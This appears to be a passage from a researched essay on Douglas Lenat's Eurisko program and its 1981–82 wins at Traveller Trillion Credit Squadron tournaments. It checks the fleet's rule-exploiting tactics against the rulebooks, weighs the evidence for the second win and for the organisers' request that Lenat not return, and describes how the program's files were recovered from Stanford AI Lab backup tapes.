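Players still dispute whether the drop tanks made the fleet illegitimate. In Pete's thread, jec10 argues that they were an "egregious" abuse and that the fleet never realistically met the jump requirement. In jec10's view, the fleet broke the principle of the contest even if it followed the letter of the rules. Hagler had raised a practical objection in 1995. None of the large ships could jump without its tanks, so an enemy could shoot the tanks off, retreat to a safe distance, and wait about a month for the fleet to run out of fuel. A player in *What is a Safari Ship?* adds that the design would have failed at once if fleets had been required to jump from one battle to the next.

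Two players in that thread also disagree about whether the Eurisko had enough crew. High Guard sets a ship's crew by its tonnage, and one player thinks this should include the drop tanks, which would mean a loaded Eurisko had too few people aboard. The other replies that GDW's detailed rules on external fuel never mention extra crew. Neither has found a definition of "the ship's tonnage" that would settle the matter.

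Carlobrand defends the fleet by quoting the conditions, which required the squadron to be capable of jump-3 but did not require it to be able to leave again after the battle. Freighters could have brought new tanks anyway. He also thinks referees can't fairly reject a design as unrealistic in a game with an endless supply of missiles, unless they announce the requirement beforehand. Pete agrees that the tanks were legal, but thinks the lifeboat tactic went well beyond what was acceptable.

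GDW had also used drop tanks itself. According to a player in *What is a Safari Ship?*, an early issue of the magazine described a warship with a hull of about 240 tons and drop tanks of about 160 tons, and the 1980 rulebook included a version with a 300-ton hull and 100 tons of tanks. Lenat's tanks were half the size of the hull, between those two ratios. GDW's later rules made external tanks easy to damage, but this would not have hurt a fleet that dropped them before fighting.

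The defenders have the better case on legality. Lenat reports that GDW was going to ban drop tanks for the 1983 tournament, which would have been unnecessary if the existing rules already excluded them. The fleet would have been useless in a real campaign, as the critics say, but tournament fleets never had to travel between battles.

Lenat wrote that Eurisko had found "anomalies, fortuitous interactions among rules, unrealistic loopholes", and that little of it might apply to real naval design. The fleet list supports his point about loopholes. It has armour at the legal maximum, a total price just under the limit, and streamlined hulls on exactly the ships needed to pass the fuel test. These choices suggest that a person or program was working closely from the rules.

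Either a program that simulated thousands of battles or a patient player with a calculator could have arrived at these ships, so the fleet's design doesn't show which one did. Even jec10, who would have disqualified the fleet, says most players have since confirmed the same optimum by trial and error, and the runner-up brought a similar fleet to the same tournament.

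## The 1982 win, the rule changes and the request not to return

### The evidence for a second win

Lenat's second victory is much less documented than his first. GDW reported the 1981 result in its magazine and printed the ship designs. For 1982, the earliest account that players cite is Lenat's long paper, which the journal received in August of that year. Johnson heard about the win from Lenat, and Drexler's book, which also quotes Lenat, repeats it. Neither writer says where the tournament took place or names an opponent. Players such as Pete put it at Origins 1982, which fits GDW's practice the year before.

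Players have long looked for the 1982 fleet designs. In *Eurisko/Doug Lenat*, an early forum thread, FlightCommanderSolitude asked for the designs from both years, searched a mailing-list archive without success, and then posted what a member of the fan group ct-starships had sent. Judging by a player's reply to doomhunk in *Eurisko & Trillion Credit Squadron Tournaments*, that group's file lists the whole 1981 fleet of 75 armoured rocks and 21 other ships. The player mentions no second fleet. Pete's thread produced no list for 1982 either, and in 2025 *Note to Self* was still "unable to locate" one.

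None of these players cites a printed result for 1982 either, although one may exist. The hobby press was still covering the conventions: issue 56 of The Space Gamer carried an overview of Gen Con and news of miniatures released at Origins. JTAS had published the winners once and could have done so again. A results page in either magazine would settle whether Eurisko won in 1982. Without one, the evidence for the second win is Lenat's own account and players' later acceptance of it.

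That acceptance is weak evidence, because most of the players learned of the win from the same few articles. When doomhunk writes that Eurisko won both years, he adds "to the best of my knowledge". Acceptance is slightly stronger evidence when it comes from people who dislike the story. One poster in *Trillion Credit Squadron, the 1981 tournament!* thinks the legend is mostly publicity and that referees should have disqualified the first fleet. He still treats Lenat's entries in "later years" as fact, and says some opponents had not yet learned to build smaller ships.

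People at GDW don't seem to have disputed the win. A later page of Pete's thread has second-hand remarks from two of them, Loren Wiseman and Marc Miller, Traveller's designer. Miller says nobody at the time understood Lenat as "a real-world genius". Neither man mentions 1982, so their remarks can't confirm the result, but neither sounds as if he thought Lenat's claim to have won was false.

A false claim would also have been risky, because Lenat submitted his paper within weeks of the event, when the referees and other entrants could easily have contradicted him. Few of them would have read an AI journal, but DaMommio and colleagues record that Drexler's version later reached the Traveller mailing list. Players there and on the forums have argued about nearly every other part of the story, but none of them names a different winner for 1982. The second win probably happened, but nothing independent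 of Lenat confirms it.

Drexler calls the 1982 win another national championship. That title is as questionable as it was in 1981, when GDW apparently ran three tournaments of equal standing. Housman wrote in his draft that he would run "all 1982 tourney play" himself, so there was probably more than one event that year too.

### The schedule that GDW had already printed

At least one important rule change after 1981 had nothing to do with Lenat, although the usual story is that the organisers changed the rules to stop Eurisko. The player who started the discussion *Trillion Credit Squadron, the 1981 tournament!* had just read the TCS book and found a schedule that set the maximum technology level at 12 for the 1981 tournaments, 13 for 1982 and 14 for 1983. Pete adds that the 1982 conditions allowed more pilots. Since the TCS book also contained instructions for entering in 1981, GDW must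 have chosen the later levels before it knew who would win. A player replying to doomhunk also remembered that GDW had announced the conditions several years ahead.

One extra technology level made a real difference to fleet design. A ship's agility depends on its spare power, and power plants at level 12 were bulky. The plant and its fuel took up 2,220 tons of a Eurisko-class ship, or 31% of the usable space inside the rock, and gave it an agility of only 2. A player in a discussion with Spinward Flow calls agility and armour the two main forms of defence and says a designer could not have both at level 12. A poster in *Trillion Credit Squadron, the 1981 tournament!* notes that power is much cheaper at level 13, which makes agility and the largest guns cheaper too.

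Lenat therefore had a reason to reconsider his fleet even if the other rules had not changed. He could have known this a year in advance, because the schedule was in the book he had used for the first tournament.

Some players believed that GDW wrote the second edition of High Guard in response to Lenat's 1981 win. Pete had read this claim but rejected it because that edition dates from 1980. A player who replied to him said that the second edition was also the one used at San Mateo, and Pete reached the same conclusion by comparing the ships in JTAS with both editions. The loopholes Lenat used were in the revised rules.

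### Changes made after the 1981 tournaments

Other changes did follow from the fleets of 1981. Housman began his draft by noting that "Rocks", his word for planetoid ships, had won the tournaments rather than the "shiny wedge shaped" ships, and that the nuclear missile was the best weapon. He expected both to become even stronger. About half of his fifteen proposals would have weakened a fleet like Lenat's or helped the fleets it beat.

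| Feature of Lenat's 1981 fleet | Housman's proposal |
|---|---|
| Unlimited missiles | Ten missiles for each launcher, with any more taking up space at 30 to the ton |
| Armour of 18 | An attacker who rolls a natural 2 for damage may roll again with the armour reduced by 6 |
| Single batteries included to absorb damage | One hit destroys a turret battery |
| Repairs during a battle | No repairs in tournament play |
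| The nearly unhittable Wasp | A natural 12 always hits a fighter |
| Drop tanks | The fleet must include tugs that can move the tanks at 1 G |

He also wanted to make very large guns harder to knock out, because he thought they lost strength too quickly to be worth their price. Most of Lenat's opponents in 1981 had relied on such guns.

Housman's complaints closely match Lenat's fleet, but he presents them as problems with the game, not with one entrant. He uses plurals, writing that "designers" buy single batteries for protection and that the rocks had won "tournaments". If *Note to Self* is right that the other two national winners of 1981 had conventional fleets, he must have been counting smaller events too. Some of his complaints don't apply to Lenat's main warships. One is about small missile ships with the two weakest computers, while the Eurisko class had a model 6. Another is about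 players who used robots to get around the limit on pilots.

Lenat gave a similar explanation in 1982. He wrote that the directors were chagrined because a bizarre fleet had won and a less extreme version of it had come second, and that they changed the rules for later years as a result. As far as anyone knows, the runner-up had no program like Eurisko, and a rule against heavily armoured missile ships would have hurt him as much as Lenat. So the organisers were probably trying to stop a type of fleet. The story that they set out to defeat a computer came later, and it attributes all the trouble caused by that type of fleet to the program.

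It is harder to say which changes took effect, because nobody has produced the final rules. Housman had tried his modifications only in consolation rounds, the games for players already knocked out, and he planned to keep them there until someone officially adopted them. Lenat mentions one change for 1982 in his paper, a slower exchange of ships between the battle line and the reserve. Pete found that people disagreed about whether the tournament had special rules beyond those in the book, and his best guess was that it "probably" did.

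There is better evidence for the ban on drop tanks, but it did not begin until 1983, too late to affect either win. Tom R found it in a collection of corrections to the Traveller books, which prohibits fleets that "rely on drop tanks to meet the required jump parameter". He found no such rule in the tournament pages of his own copy of TCS. Another player in Pete's discussion says that the organisers banned the tanks because of Eurisko, which is very likely true.

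### A week's notice

Lenat told Johnson that the organisers "didn't announce the final new set of rules until a week or so before" the 1982 tournament. He said this would not have been enough time for the program to find a winning fleet in the first year. Johnson attributes the second win to general heuristics that Eurisko had learned in 1981 and could apply to a new version of the game. The short notice therefore matters to the claim that the program had learned something lasting.

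No other source confirms the timing, but it could well be right for the final rules, which were still unsettled in February and could easily have changed again before July. Two people, identified only as BE and THS, wrote comments into the surviving copy of Housman's draft, which repeatedly differed from what they had expected. THS had understood that dice would decide when a large gun was hit, but Housman proposed to count hits and remove a gun at fixed intervals. BE asked whether the thirty-turn limit they had discussed would still apply.

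But Lenat knew what kind of changes to expect far more than a week ahead. The annotated draft in his Stanford files is dated about five months before the tournament. BE's notes, which Lenat kept, refer to conversations about the rules with Housman, who ran tournaments. Lenat also knew the technology level already from the printed schedule. He could have spent the spring running Eurisko on likely versions of the rules and used the last week for adjustments.

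There is no record that he did. Still, the file makes it unlikely that Lenat and the program had to start almost from nothing, although Johnson's readers would naturally assume so. The second win is weaker evidence for Eurisko's general heuristics than it would be if the new rules had come as a surprise.

Wiseman's recollection suggests there was less contact. Don McKinney once asked him why GDW had not invited Lenat to suggest changes that would lead to the kinds of ships the company wanted. Wiseman answered, "um... because we didn't think to ask?" McKinney suspected that GDW saw Lenat as more of a nuisance than a help. Both accounts can be true if Housman talked to people around Lenat but GDW never consulted Lenat himself.

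### Two incompatible descriptions of the fleet

The ship list supports Johnson's 1984 description of a slow, heavily armoured first fleet. But Lenat, interviewed by Gladwell for a 2009 article, described an "astronomical" number of small ships with powerful weapons but "absolutely no defense and no mobility", each of which a single hit would sink. Both descriptions can't be true of the 1981 fleet, and some sceptics take the contradiction as a sign that Lenat made up his stories.

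The 2009 version more likely comes from a mix-up between the two years. Carlobrand, who had read Lenat's paper, says Lenat hinted in it that his 1982 fleet was all attack, whereas his 1981 fleet had been all defence. Other players describe the 1982 fleet as fast and unarmoured.

| | 1981 fleet, from the ship list | 1982 fleet, as players understand it | Lenat in 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of ships | 96 | Many | "Astronomical" |
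| Mobility | Slow | Fast | None |
| Armour | The legal maximum | Little or none | None |
| Weapons | Many weak batteries | Chosen for attack | Powerful |

The 2009 version's claim that the ships lacked mobility exaggerates the slowness of the 1981 fleet, whose main ships could manage only 2 G. The missing armour and powerful weapons fit the 1982 fleet. The "astronomical" number of ships fits neither year very well, since the rules limited the number of pilots. Still, 96 ships would have looked like a lot next to an opponent's twenty.

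Other people have confused the two years in much the same way, and the *Technology Review* article may have done so in describing small, agile ships. A player called djg_p, replying to doomhunk, remembered reading a magazine article in which Eurisko won the first year with tiny, very agile craft and the second with heavy armour, the reverse of the usual account. djg_p also recalled that the organisers had barred only Eurisko from using small craft in 1982, and that the contest had used MegaTraveller, a different edition of the game. Another player corrected the edition and doubted that Eurisko had faced any special restriction.

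Lenat also had little reason to invent a story in 2009. He had published a correct description of the first fleet in the early 1980s, and GDW had printed the ships, so anyone could have caught a false description. The new version didn't make the program look cleverer. It suited an article about weak competitors who beat strong ones, and the interview may have brought out the parts of Lenat's memory that fitted. He was also recalling events from 28 years earlier.

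This explanation depends on the 1982 fleet having been lightly armoured, and the evidence for that is thin and seems to come entirely from the hint in Lenat's paper. The player who contrasts slow rocks with fast, unarmoured ships begins "If I have understood correctly". The comments under the *Note to Self* post include the qualifier "apparently", and Pete ends a similar suggestion with "maybe". A few players have believed otherwise. One poster in *Trillion Credit Squadron, the 1981 tournament!* complains that the second year's rules still allowed large groups of buffered planetoids, and another then asks to see the "'82 buffered planetoid fleet".

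Pete tried to work out what the second fleet looked like. He assumed that the referees had ended repairs behind an unhittable ship, and that Lenat would expect opponents to copy his 1981 rocks. Choosing the range of the battle would help to beat such opponents, and the more agile fleet had the better chance of choosing it. Pete therefore imagined many fast ships with lasers and energy weapons, built to fight at short range. This would also explain why damaged ships sink themselves in Lenat's paper, since a slow ship would reduce the whole fleet's agility. Pete added that he was "probably wrong".

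His reconstruction fits the higher technology level and Lenat's hint, so a fast attacking fleet is the best guess for 1982, though nobody has seen the ships since the tournament. Where Lenat's accounts differ, the ones from 1982 to 1984 are much more trustworthy than the 2009 interview.

### The request not to enter in 1983

Lenat's fullest account of what happened next is in Johnson's article. The organisers were "very unhappy" about the second win and "basically asked us not to compete again". The request came with a threat to end the tournaments. Later writers gradually changed the story.

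| Account | What the organisers did |
|---|---|
| Johnson, 1984, quoting Lenat | Asked him not to compete, and said they would end the tournaments if he entered and won |
| Drexler, 1986 | Told him they would cancel the competition if he entered and won |
| *Technology Review*, quoted in *Trillion Credit Squadron, the 1981 tournament!* | Threatened to cancel the tournament if he entered |
| doomhunk, opening post | Banned Eurisko from the 1983 tournament |
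| djg_p, recalling a magazine article | Banned Eurisko from all future tournaments |
| *Note to Self*, 2025 | Asked him "not to participate" |

Drexler mentions the threat to end the tournament but not the request that Lenat stay away. In the *Technology Review* version, the tournament would end if Lenat entered, even if he lost. Only players' recollections mention a ban. When one player, doomhunk, said Lenat had been banned, another replied almost at once that the organisers had convinced him not to enter, and doomhunk conceded that the word was "open to interpretation". Lenat never told Johnson that anyone had banned him, and he would have had no reason to play down a ban.

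Accounts of the admiral's title changed in a similar way. Johnson links it to the 1981 win, but in *Technology Review* Lenat is content to retire with it. A player in doomhunk's thread had read "somewhere else" that Lenat was offered the title "Grand Admiral of the Imperium" as a gift for not playing again. If Johnson has the order right, the title was a prize for winning and could not have been a reward for leaving. But Johnson wrote after both tournaments and may have combined honours from two years in one sentence. No one in these discussions quotes GDW about a title.

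One online critic of the Eurisko story says that people who ran the tournament denied making the threat, but the critic was writing from memory, about ten years after reading the discussions, and could not link to them. According to the critic, they took place on Usenet and on the forum of Steve Jackson Games, the company of The Space Gamer's publisher. Pete did find what he called an "interesting comment" from Wiseman on that forum, but he neither quoted it nor said what it was about, and no copy has turned up. It could be the denial or something else, such as a comment about the rules. Another player remembered several conversations about the tournament that involved Wiseman, and regretted that it was too late to ask him.

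The critic also objects that GDW had no need to threaten its own event, because it could have banned Lenat or prohibited computers. But either ban would have been awkward. Lenat had won twice with fleets that the referees had accepted, and the printed conditions that players quote contain no rule about computers. GDW would have had to exclude a champion for winning, or write a rule about how people designed ships at home, which no referee could enforce. A private request would have avoided both problems.

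The organisers also had an understandable reason to want Lenat gone. The last player to post in doomhunk's thread says that people entered to have fun and Lenat had in effect made them test subjects in a computer science experiment. The player compares this to finding the New York Yankees in an office softball league, which "might be fun once". This is a player's guess at how the organisers felt, but it agrees with McKinney's impression that GDW considered Lenat a nuisance.

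The alleged threat may originally have been milder. In doomhunk's summary of the press reports, there would be "little point" in running the tournament if Lenat entered a third time, so it would be discontinued. An organiser could have said this as a complaint about falling interest, without meaning to force Lenat out. Lenat's phrase "basically asked us" suggests he was summarising a conversation, and he doesn't say who spoke to him or whether anyone put the request in writing.

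Lenat's 1983 paper doesn't mention the request that he not return. It does report the planned ban on drop tanks, so the organisers were still trying to fix the game by changing its rules. They may have approached Lenat only after he submitted the paper, or he may have thought the request unsuitable for a journal. The first known account of the request is from 1984, two years after the tournament.

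Someone connected with the tournament probably asked Lenat to stay away, but there is no evidence that he was banned. The request fits what GDW's people later said about him, and he described it while the organisers could still object. The threat to end the tournaments is less certain, because the evidence consists of Lenat's word and a denial that nobody can now produce.

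## Three tactics checked against the rulebooks

Lenat's papers describe several ways Eurisko exploited the game's rules, and three have become part of the legend: a tiny ship that nobody could hit, a fuel tender that doubled as a warship, and a damaged ship that sank itself. In 2021 the online critic who recalled the organisers' denial of the threat also compared these stories with High Guard and TCS. The critic thought that most of them were incompatible with the rules and that the self-sinking ships were pure invention.

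All three tactics depend on how a round of combat works. Players quote the relevant steps from the 1980 edition of High Guard in the forum thread *High Guarding again*. At the start of each round, both sides sort their ships into the line of battle and the reserve. The line screens the reserve, whose ships cannot fire or be fired on. When every ship in the line has lost the ability to fire an offensive weapon, the opponent makes a breakthrough and can fire on the reserve, whose ships may defend themselves but may not fire back.

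Several players find this unrealistic. One points out that a single 200-ton trading ship with one laser could screen any number of ships of any size for as long as the laser worked. Another adds, in *Big Naval Ships in the Traveller Universe*, that the screening ship needs neither a manoeuvre drive nor agility. Lenat's lifeboat was therefore an extreme version of something the printed rules already allowed.

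### The unhittable lifeboat

The lifeboat first appeared by accident in a simulation. The winning side could not hit the only surviving ship of an otherwise awful fleet, round after round. Lenat describes the ship as "very small, unarmored, and super agile". Lenat (1983) writes in *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search*, a companion paper in the same journal volume, that the ship he took to the 1981 tournament had "no offense whatsoever".

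He had two uses for such a ship. As a lone survivor, it could save a draw. In the final, he planned to have it hold the line alone while the rest of the fleet withdrew, made repairs and came back to start the battle again.

The critic objects that an unarmed survivor could not have saved a draw, because a fleet with no working weapons lost under the tournament rules. The critic doesn't quote that rule, but the breakthrough rule undermines Lenat's plan for the final just as much. If the only ship in the line had no offensive weapon, the opponent could fire past it at the ships under repair.

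The objection fails because the lifeboat in the published ship list was armed. *Note to Self* gives the Wasp's code as A90ZZF2-J00000-00009-0. The J is in the same position as the J in the Eurisko's code, so the Wasp had armour of 18. The zeros after it mean the ship had no sandcasters, screens or other active defences. In the next group, the zeros mean it had no lasers, energy weapons, particle accelerators or meson guns, and the 9 is the rating of its one missile battery. While that battery worked, the Wasp could legally screen the whole fleet.

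The two Zs stand where the code normally gives the ratings of the manoeuvre drive and power plant, which is odd because no ship in the game can accelerate at more than 6 G. They probably identify standard engines from the basic Traveller rules. One player's frigate design in *High Guarding again* has a manoeuvre drive labelled Z, which is rated 6 and takes up only 47 tons. Such compact engines would explain how a heavily armoured rock could also have an agility of 6.

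Lenat's descriptions therefore don't match the ship he entered. "Unarmored" may be right for the ship in the early simulation, which he could have improved before July. But when he says it had no weapons, he is referring to the tournament, and all six classes in the list carried missiles. He also wrongly says the lifeboat killer has no armour. The published Queller had armour of 11, but otherwise fits his account of a slow ship with the largest possible computer and one enormous particle accelerator. He may have been describing both ships as they first appeared in the simulations.

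### The chance of hitting a Wasp

An attacker in High Guard rolls two dice and must reach a number that depends on the weapon and its rating. The target's agility reduces the roll, and the roll shifts in favour of the side with the better computer. Small size also reduces it, by 2 for craft under 100 tons and, on the usual reading of the table, by 1 for a ship of 1,000 tons. The Wasp had the same computer as the Queller, so no opponent could have had a better one. An attacker with an equally good computer would subtract 7 from the roll for the Wasp's agility and size.

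Lenat prints the numbers energy guns need to hit, as recorded in one of Eurisko's units. At short range, the weakest battery needs 8 and the strongest needs 4. At long range, energy guns cannot hit.

A player in Pete's thread estimates that one of the heaviest missile batteries would need about 60 rounds to destroy ten fighters at long range and 120 at short range. If each hit destroys a fighter, the chance of hitting is 1 in 6 at long range, which means rolling at least 10, and 1 in 12 at short range, which means rolling at least 11. Attackers subtract 8 from the roll against a fighter with agility 6, so without that penalty the battery must need 2 at long range and 3 at short range.

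| Weapon | Normal number | Number against a Wasp | Chance of a hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heaviest missile battery, long range | 2 | 9 | 28% |
| Heaviest missile battery, short range | 3 | 10 | 17% |
| Energy guns rated 8 or 9, short range | 4 | 11 | 8% |
| Energy guns rated 6 or 7, short range | 5 | 12 | 3% |
| Energy guns rated 5 or less, short range | 6 to 8 | 13 to 15 | None |

The Wasp could be hit, though most small weapons had little or no chance of hitting it. Lenat gives no numbers for the huge guns that most entrants relied on. He says only that the Queller's accelerator was barely accurate enough to hit a lifeboat, which suggests that most other large guns were not.

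A difference of one point could matter a great deal to a fleet with many small batteries. If an opponent had 2,000 missile batteries that each needed a 12, they would still hit a Wasp about 56 times in a round. If the opponent's computer were one model worse, they could never hit it. A player in Pete's thread similarly says that one extra deduction can make all small missile batteries useless at technology level 15.

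The Wasp could also survive several hits. A heavy nuclear missile battery has a damage total between 14 and 24 against armour of 18, and totals this high mostly damage weapons. Because the Wasp had only one battery, these hits would lower the battery's rating instead of removing it at once. If each hit took off one point, an attacker would need nine hits, or about 32 shots from heavy missile batteries at long range, to disable the battery on each of Lenat's seven Wasps.

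The lifeboat could have lasted a long time against a few heavy batteries, but it would have been much less useful against Lenat's own fleet. His four Garters had 28 heavy missile batteries, enough for nearly eight hits a round at long range. At that rate, they could have silenced an enemy Wasp in about two rounds without help from the Quellers. The tactic depended on the opponent having few heavy missiles, and Lenat says that the runner-up had few large weapons of any kind.

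The lifeboat tactic also depended on having enough time for repairs. One player calculates that repairing a meson gun of the size carried by the Cisors takes about 43 rounds. Another doubts that repairs would decide most battles, but accepts that they could if a fleet had unlimited time behind an unbreakable line. The 1981 tournaments seem to have allowed enough time, since Housman complained of games that ran for hundreds of rounds without a result. Lenat says that the organisers later banned repairs, as Housman had proposed, which made the lifeboat nearly worthless.

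The critic identified the lifeboat as the Bee, the 99-ton fighter, and calculated that an attacker would subtract 8 from the roll but could still hit it. That calculation assumes emergency agility, a rule that lets a ship dodge better if it doesn't fire. The Bee's normal agility was 0, so it could dodge well only by not firing, and a ship that can't fire is a poor choice to hold the line alone. The Wasp could do both, and Pete also identifies it as the lifeboat. He calls the tactic "extremely gamey" but thinks a lawyer could have defended it under the rules in force.

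### Fuel tenders in the line of battle

In the companion paper, Lenat says the rules required a fleet to keep a minimum share of its tonnage out of the battle as fuel tenders. Eurisko's fleet used warships as its tenders. Moderately damaged ships in the front line "traded places with the tenders in the rear lines".

Lenat credits the idea to a heuristic he labels R7, the rule about giving a function the same input twice, which turned addition into doubling. In his 1982 paper, he calls it H1 and also applies it outside mathematics. If Kill(x, y) means that x kills y, then Kill(x, x) is suicide. He applies it to stories too. A theft has a thief, a victim and an investigator, and a writer can get a plot by giving two of these roles to one person. In a fleet, R7 suggests making one ship both tender and warship.

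The critic replies that the rules had no minimum reserve, and that nobody would have needed a computer to think of armed tenders. The critic seems to be right about the reserve, since the players who quote the rule for forming lines mention no minimum. Lenat probably had in mind the 10% rule on refuelling, which the blog post *Wilderness Refueling* (2014) also describes.

That rule did not govern where ships stood in a battle. The forum thread *Non standard interstellar journy* includes the surrounding passage from TCS, which allows a week for refuelling at a gas giant. Most of that week is travel, since skimming the fuel takes only eight hours. Lenat also states the 10% condition in his long paper without saying that the ships had to stay out of the fighting. A rule that kept tenders in the rear would have made it hard for them to replace damaged ships at the front.

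The rest of the tactic is consistent with the rules and the ship list. The Garters and Quellers, which provided the required streamlined tankage, were both armed. Each Garter had seven heavy missile batteries and an agility of 4, twice that of a Eurisko. The conditions players quote in Pete's thread allow tenders to carry ships without jump drives and do not prohibit arming them.

Trading places was also legal in 1981, since players formed their lines again every round. The main exception was that a ship without a working manoeuvre drive could not change lines voluntarily. One player in *High Guarding again* thinks that a fast enemy should be able to chase a slow ship as it withdraws. Others reply that the ships in the reserve are screened by other ships, so they don't have to be out of range to be protected.

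The tactic may not have helped Lenat much. He had only seven of these tenders to replace damaged ships among his 75 Euriskos, and the tenders were easier to damage. A small nuclear missile battery has a damage total between 13 and 23 against a Garter, compared with 20 to 30 against a Eurisko. In the battle that Lenat calls typical, the enemy's large guns sank his ships, so they could not withdraw for repairs. Most of his later opponents resigned within two rounds. He may have used the exchange mainly in simulated battles.

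Lenat says that nobody else had used the exchange except in desperation, near the end of near-stalemates. He also says he had never seen the game played before the tournament, so he must have learned this there or from other people. He adds that the organisers made the exchange slower for 1982 because it was so powerful. No copy of the new rule has turned up. If they did change it, they may have had the lifeboat in mind, because Lenat's plan for the final required a whole fleet to withdraw at once.

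Another of Lenat's examples of R7 is a reason to be cautious about his dates. He describes a fighter that carried itself into battle and then discarded the equipment it no longer needed. He says Eurisko found this design more or less by accident and failed to recognise its value. The fighter can't be the Wasp or the Bee, which travelled inside larger ships. It sounds more like the ship named Eurisko, which had drop tanks, but Lenat says the design was illegal by 1982, while his long paper dates the ban on drop tanks to 1983. Either he meant a design that isn't in the published fleet, or he was careless about when the rules changed.

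The critic's second point is also fair. A player who had to bring tenders would naturally think of putting guns on them. R7 may have led Lenat and Eurisko to the idea, but an ordinary reading of the rules could have done the same.

### Ships that sank themselves

Lenat gives the last tactic only half a sentence in the companion paper. He says the rule changes for 1982 created more loopholes than they removed, including one in which a damaged ship "fired on (and sunk) itself" to avoid lowering the whole fleet's agility.

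The more agile fleet has a better chance of choosing short or long range in each round, as Pete assumed in his reconstruction of the 1982 fleet. As players understand the tactic, the slowest ship determines the whole fleet's agility. If engine damage reduces one ship in a fleet with agility 6 to agility 2, the fleet's agility also falls to 2, even if every other ship is intact.

The choice of range can decide which weapons work. Since energy guns can't hit at long range, a fleet that depends on them may do no damage in a round when its opponent chooses the range. Missiles are less accurate at short range, and the heaviest batteries lose half their chance of hitting a fast fighter. A player might reasonably give up one damaged ship to keep control of the range.

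The tactic makes more sense under the 1982 rules than under the 1981 rules, which let a damaged ship move to the reserve and make repairs. If the 1982 rules banned repairs and slowed the exchange between lines, a crippled ship could not have recovered and might have held back the fleet for longer. Lenat doesn't make this argument, but it is consistent with his claim that the new rules created the loophole.

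The critic objects that ships could fire only at the enemy. The short passages that players quote allow ships in the line to fire but don't specify every legal target, so they don't settle the point. But a player in Pete's thread who knows the 1980 edition says it has no rules for scuttling or self-destruction. He concludes that the tournament must have had special rules or that a referee made something up. Pete agrees that it sounds like a ruling made on the day, and also wonders whether the fleet's agility came from High Guard's normal initiative rule or from something stricter.

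Ships that fired on themselves might also have survived. According to one player in the same thread, only the largest guns can destroy ships in High Guard. Lenat says his 1982 fleet had no large weapons, although he also mentions a ship with massive offensive power. An ordinary ship that shot itself with small weapons might only lose more fuel or engine power, which could make the fleet even slower. A ruling that let players remove their own damaged ships would have worked better than having the ships fire on themselves.

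Players have suggested other ways for a crew to destroy its own ship. In *High Guarding again*, one player proposes damaging the jump drive while it holds energy, perhaps with explosives or grenades. Another finds the explosion implausible and says such ideas are a matter of taste. A referee could allow them in a role-playing campaign, but they aren't part of the printed combat sequence.

Retellings have made the tactic sound more like an order from the fleet's commander. One player in Pete's thread remembers it as "shoot your own slowest boat", which means other ships do the firing. That would avoid the problem of small weapons if one of those ships had a large gun, but the rules would still have to allow firing at a friendly ship.

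Lenat doesn't say that any ship sank itself during a tournament battle, only that the loophole involved having such a ship, so the sinking may have happened only in Eurisko's simulations. The simulator might have allowed a target that a referee would have rejected. Another example in Lenat's long paper also seems to come from outside the published fleet. He says that Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 crew and gave them 101, because the first crew hit would then reduce the number only to 100. None of the crews printed for the 1981 ships is close to 101, although the list omits the figure for the Cisor.

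The critic's charge of fabrication is therefore too strong. The printed rules don't provide for the tactic, but a lost tournament rule or referee's ruling could have made it legal. The tactic also has a clear purpose and fits the other changes Lenat reports for 1982.

| Tactic or claim | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An armed lifeboat screens the fleet during repairs, 1981 | Consistent with the rules | The Wasp had a missile battery, so it could hold the line |
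| The lifeboat has no weapons | Contradicted | The ship list shows a missile battery, and an unarmed ship could not prevent a breakthrough |
| Fuel tenders serve as warships and replace damaged ships, 1981 | Consistent with the rules | The tenders were armed, and players formed new lines every round |
| A minimum tonnage of tenders must stay out of battle | Contradicted | The 10% rule concerned refuelling |
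| Damaged ships sink themselves, 1982 | Possible only under a lost ruling | The printed rules have no procedure for it |

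## What the recovered files contain

Eurisko's code could show whether its battle simulator let a damaged ship fire on itself, but Lenat never published it. He had shared AM's code more openly. In his thesis he listed the program's four files and said where to find them on SUMEX, a Stanford computer for AI research in medicine, adding, "So if you want to steal AM, take all four files!" When people asked him for the programs in later decades, he said he had kept no copy of either, according to *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, the web page where a programmer called White_Flame announced the recovery of the files.

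In the LessWrong discussion *lets reimplement eurisko*, one commenter finds it "extremely difficult to believe that Eurisko actually worked as advertised", given how Lenat responded to requests for the code. The same commenter is astounded that researchers, textbook authors and journalists took his word for it. That complaint is fair, because nobody could repeat Lenat's results without the program. His reluctance to share it is weaker grounds for doubt, since researchers keep code private for many reasons, but it is odd that he kept no copy. White_Flame says Lenat originally intended Cyc, his later and much larger project, to supply Eurisko with knowledge.

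### How the files came to light

The files survived because the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (SAIL) backed up its computer to tape. The "DART" in SAILDART is the name of the backup program, short for Dump and Restore Technique. In *SAILDART Prolegomenon 2018*, Baumgart (2018) dates the first tape to November 1972 and the last to August 1990, and counts 229 reels in the final set. Baumgart, a former graduate student at the laboratory, began working on the tapes at the request of its founder, John McCarthy. Copies have circulated since 1998. Stanford University Libraries also has the backups. Its collection guide, *Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory records*, says that some of the material is restricted and directs readers to the SAILDART website for the public part.

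The tapes cover every year in which Lenat worked on Eurisko. His answer about copies is easier to believe because the laboratory backed up its whole file system, so the tapes preserved his files even if he lost or deleted his own copies. He may not have known that Eurisko was on the tapes, or he may have known and preferred not to mention it.

A password protected Lenat's part of the archive while he was alive, so nobody had come across the files in a web search. The files became public after he died in August 2023.

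On 24 November 2023, White_Flame remarked to another enthusiast, aindilis, in an online chat that it was funny that Lenat had encouraged people to download AM but became so protective of his software a few years later. White_Flame looked up the passage in the thesis and noticed the file names TOP6, CON6 and UTIL6. These were much easier to search for than "AM", and searching for them led to SAILDART. Lenat's files were there under his initials, DBL, and included AM, Eurisko and material connected with Traveller.

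The files are very unlikely to be forged. The names in them match ones that Lenat printed in 1976, and the archive that held them had circulated for 25 years.

### What is in Lenat's area

AM had its own project area on the SAIL computer, so it was easy to collect. Eurisko and the Traveller material were mixed in with Lenat's other work, so White_Flame had to search further, with some help from an index Lenat had left in a file called WHERE. By 2 January 2024, White_Flame had roughly sorted the areas by topic in a wiki attached to Eurisko's online repository.

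Even the AM files mix material from different dates. In the notes to the AM repository, *Douglas Lenat's AM from SAIL archives circa 1977*, white-flame explains that somebody split TOP6 into two files, TA and TB, after Lenat wrote his thesis. CON6 is much newer than the other files, and white-flame warns that AM may need an older version that is still in the archive. Anyone who downloads the newest version of every file may therefore have a combination that Lenat never ran. The same could be true of Eurisko, whose files are harder to separate from their surroundings.

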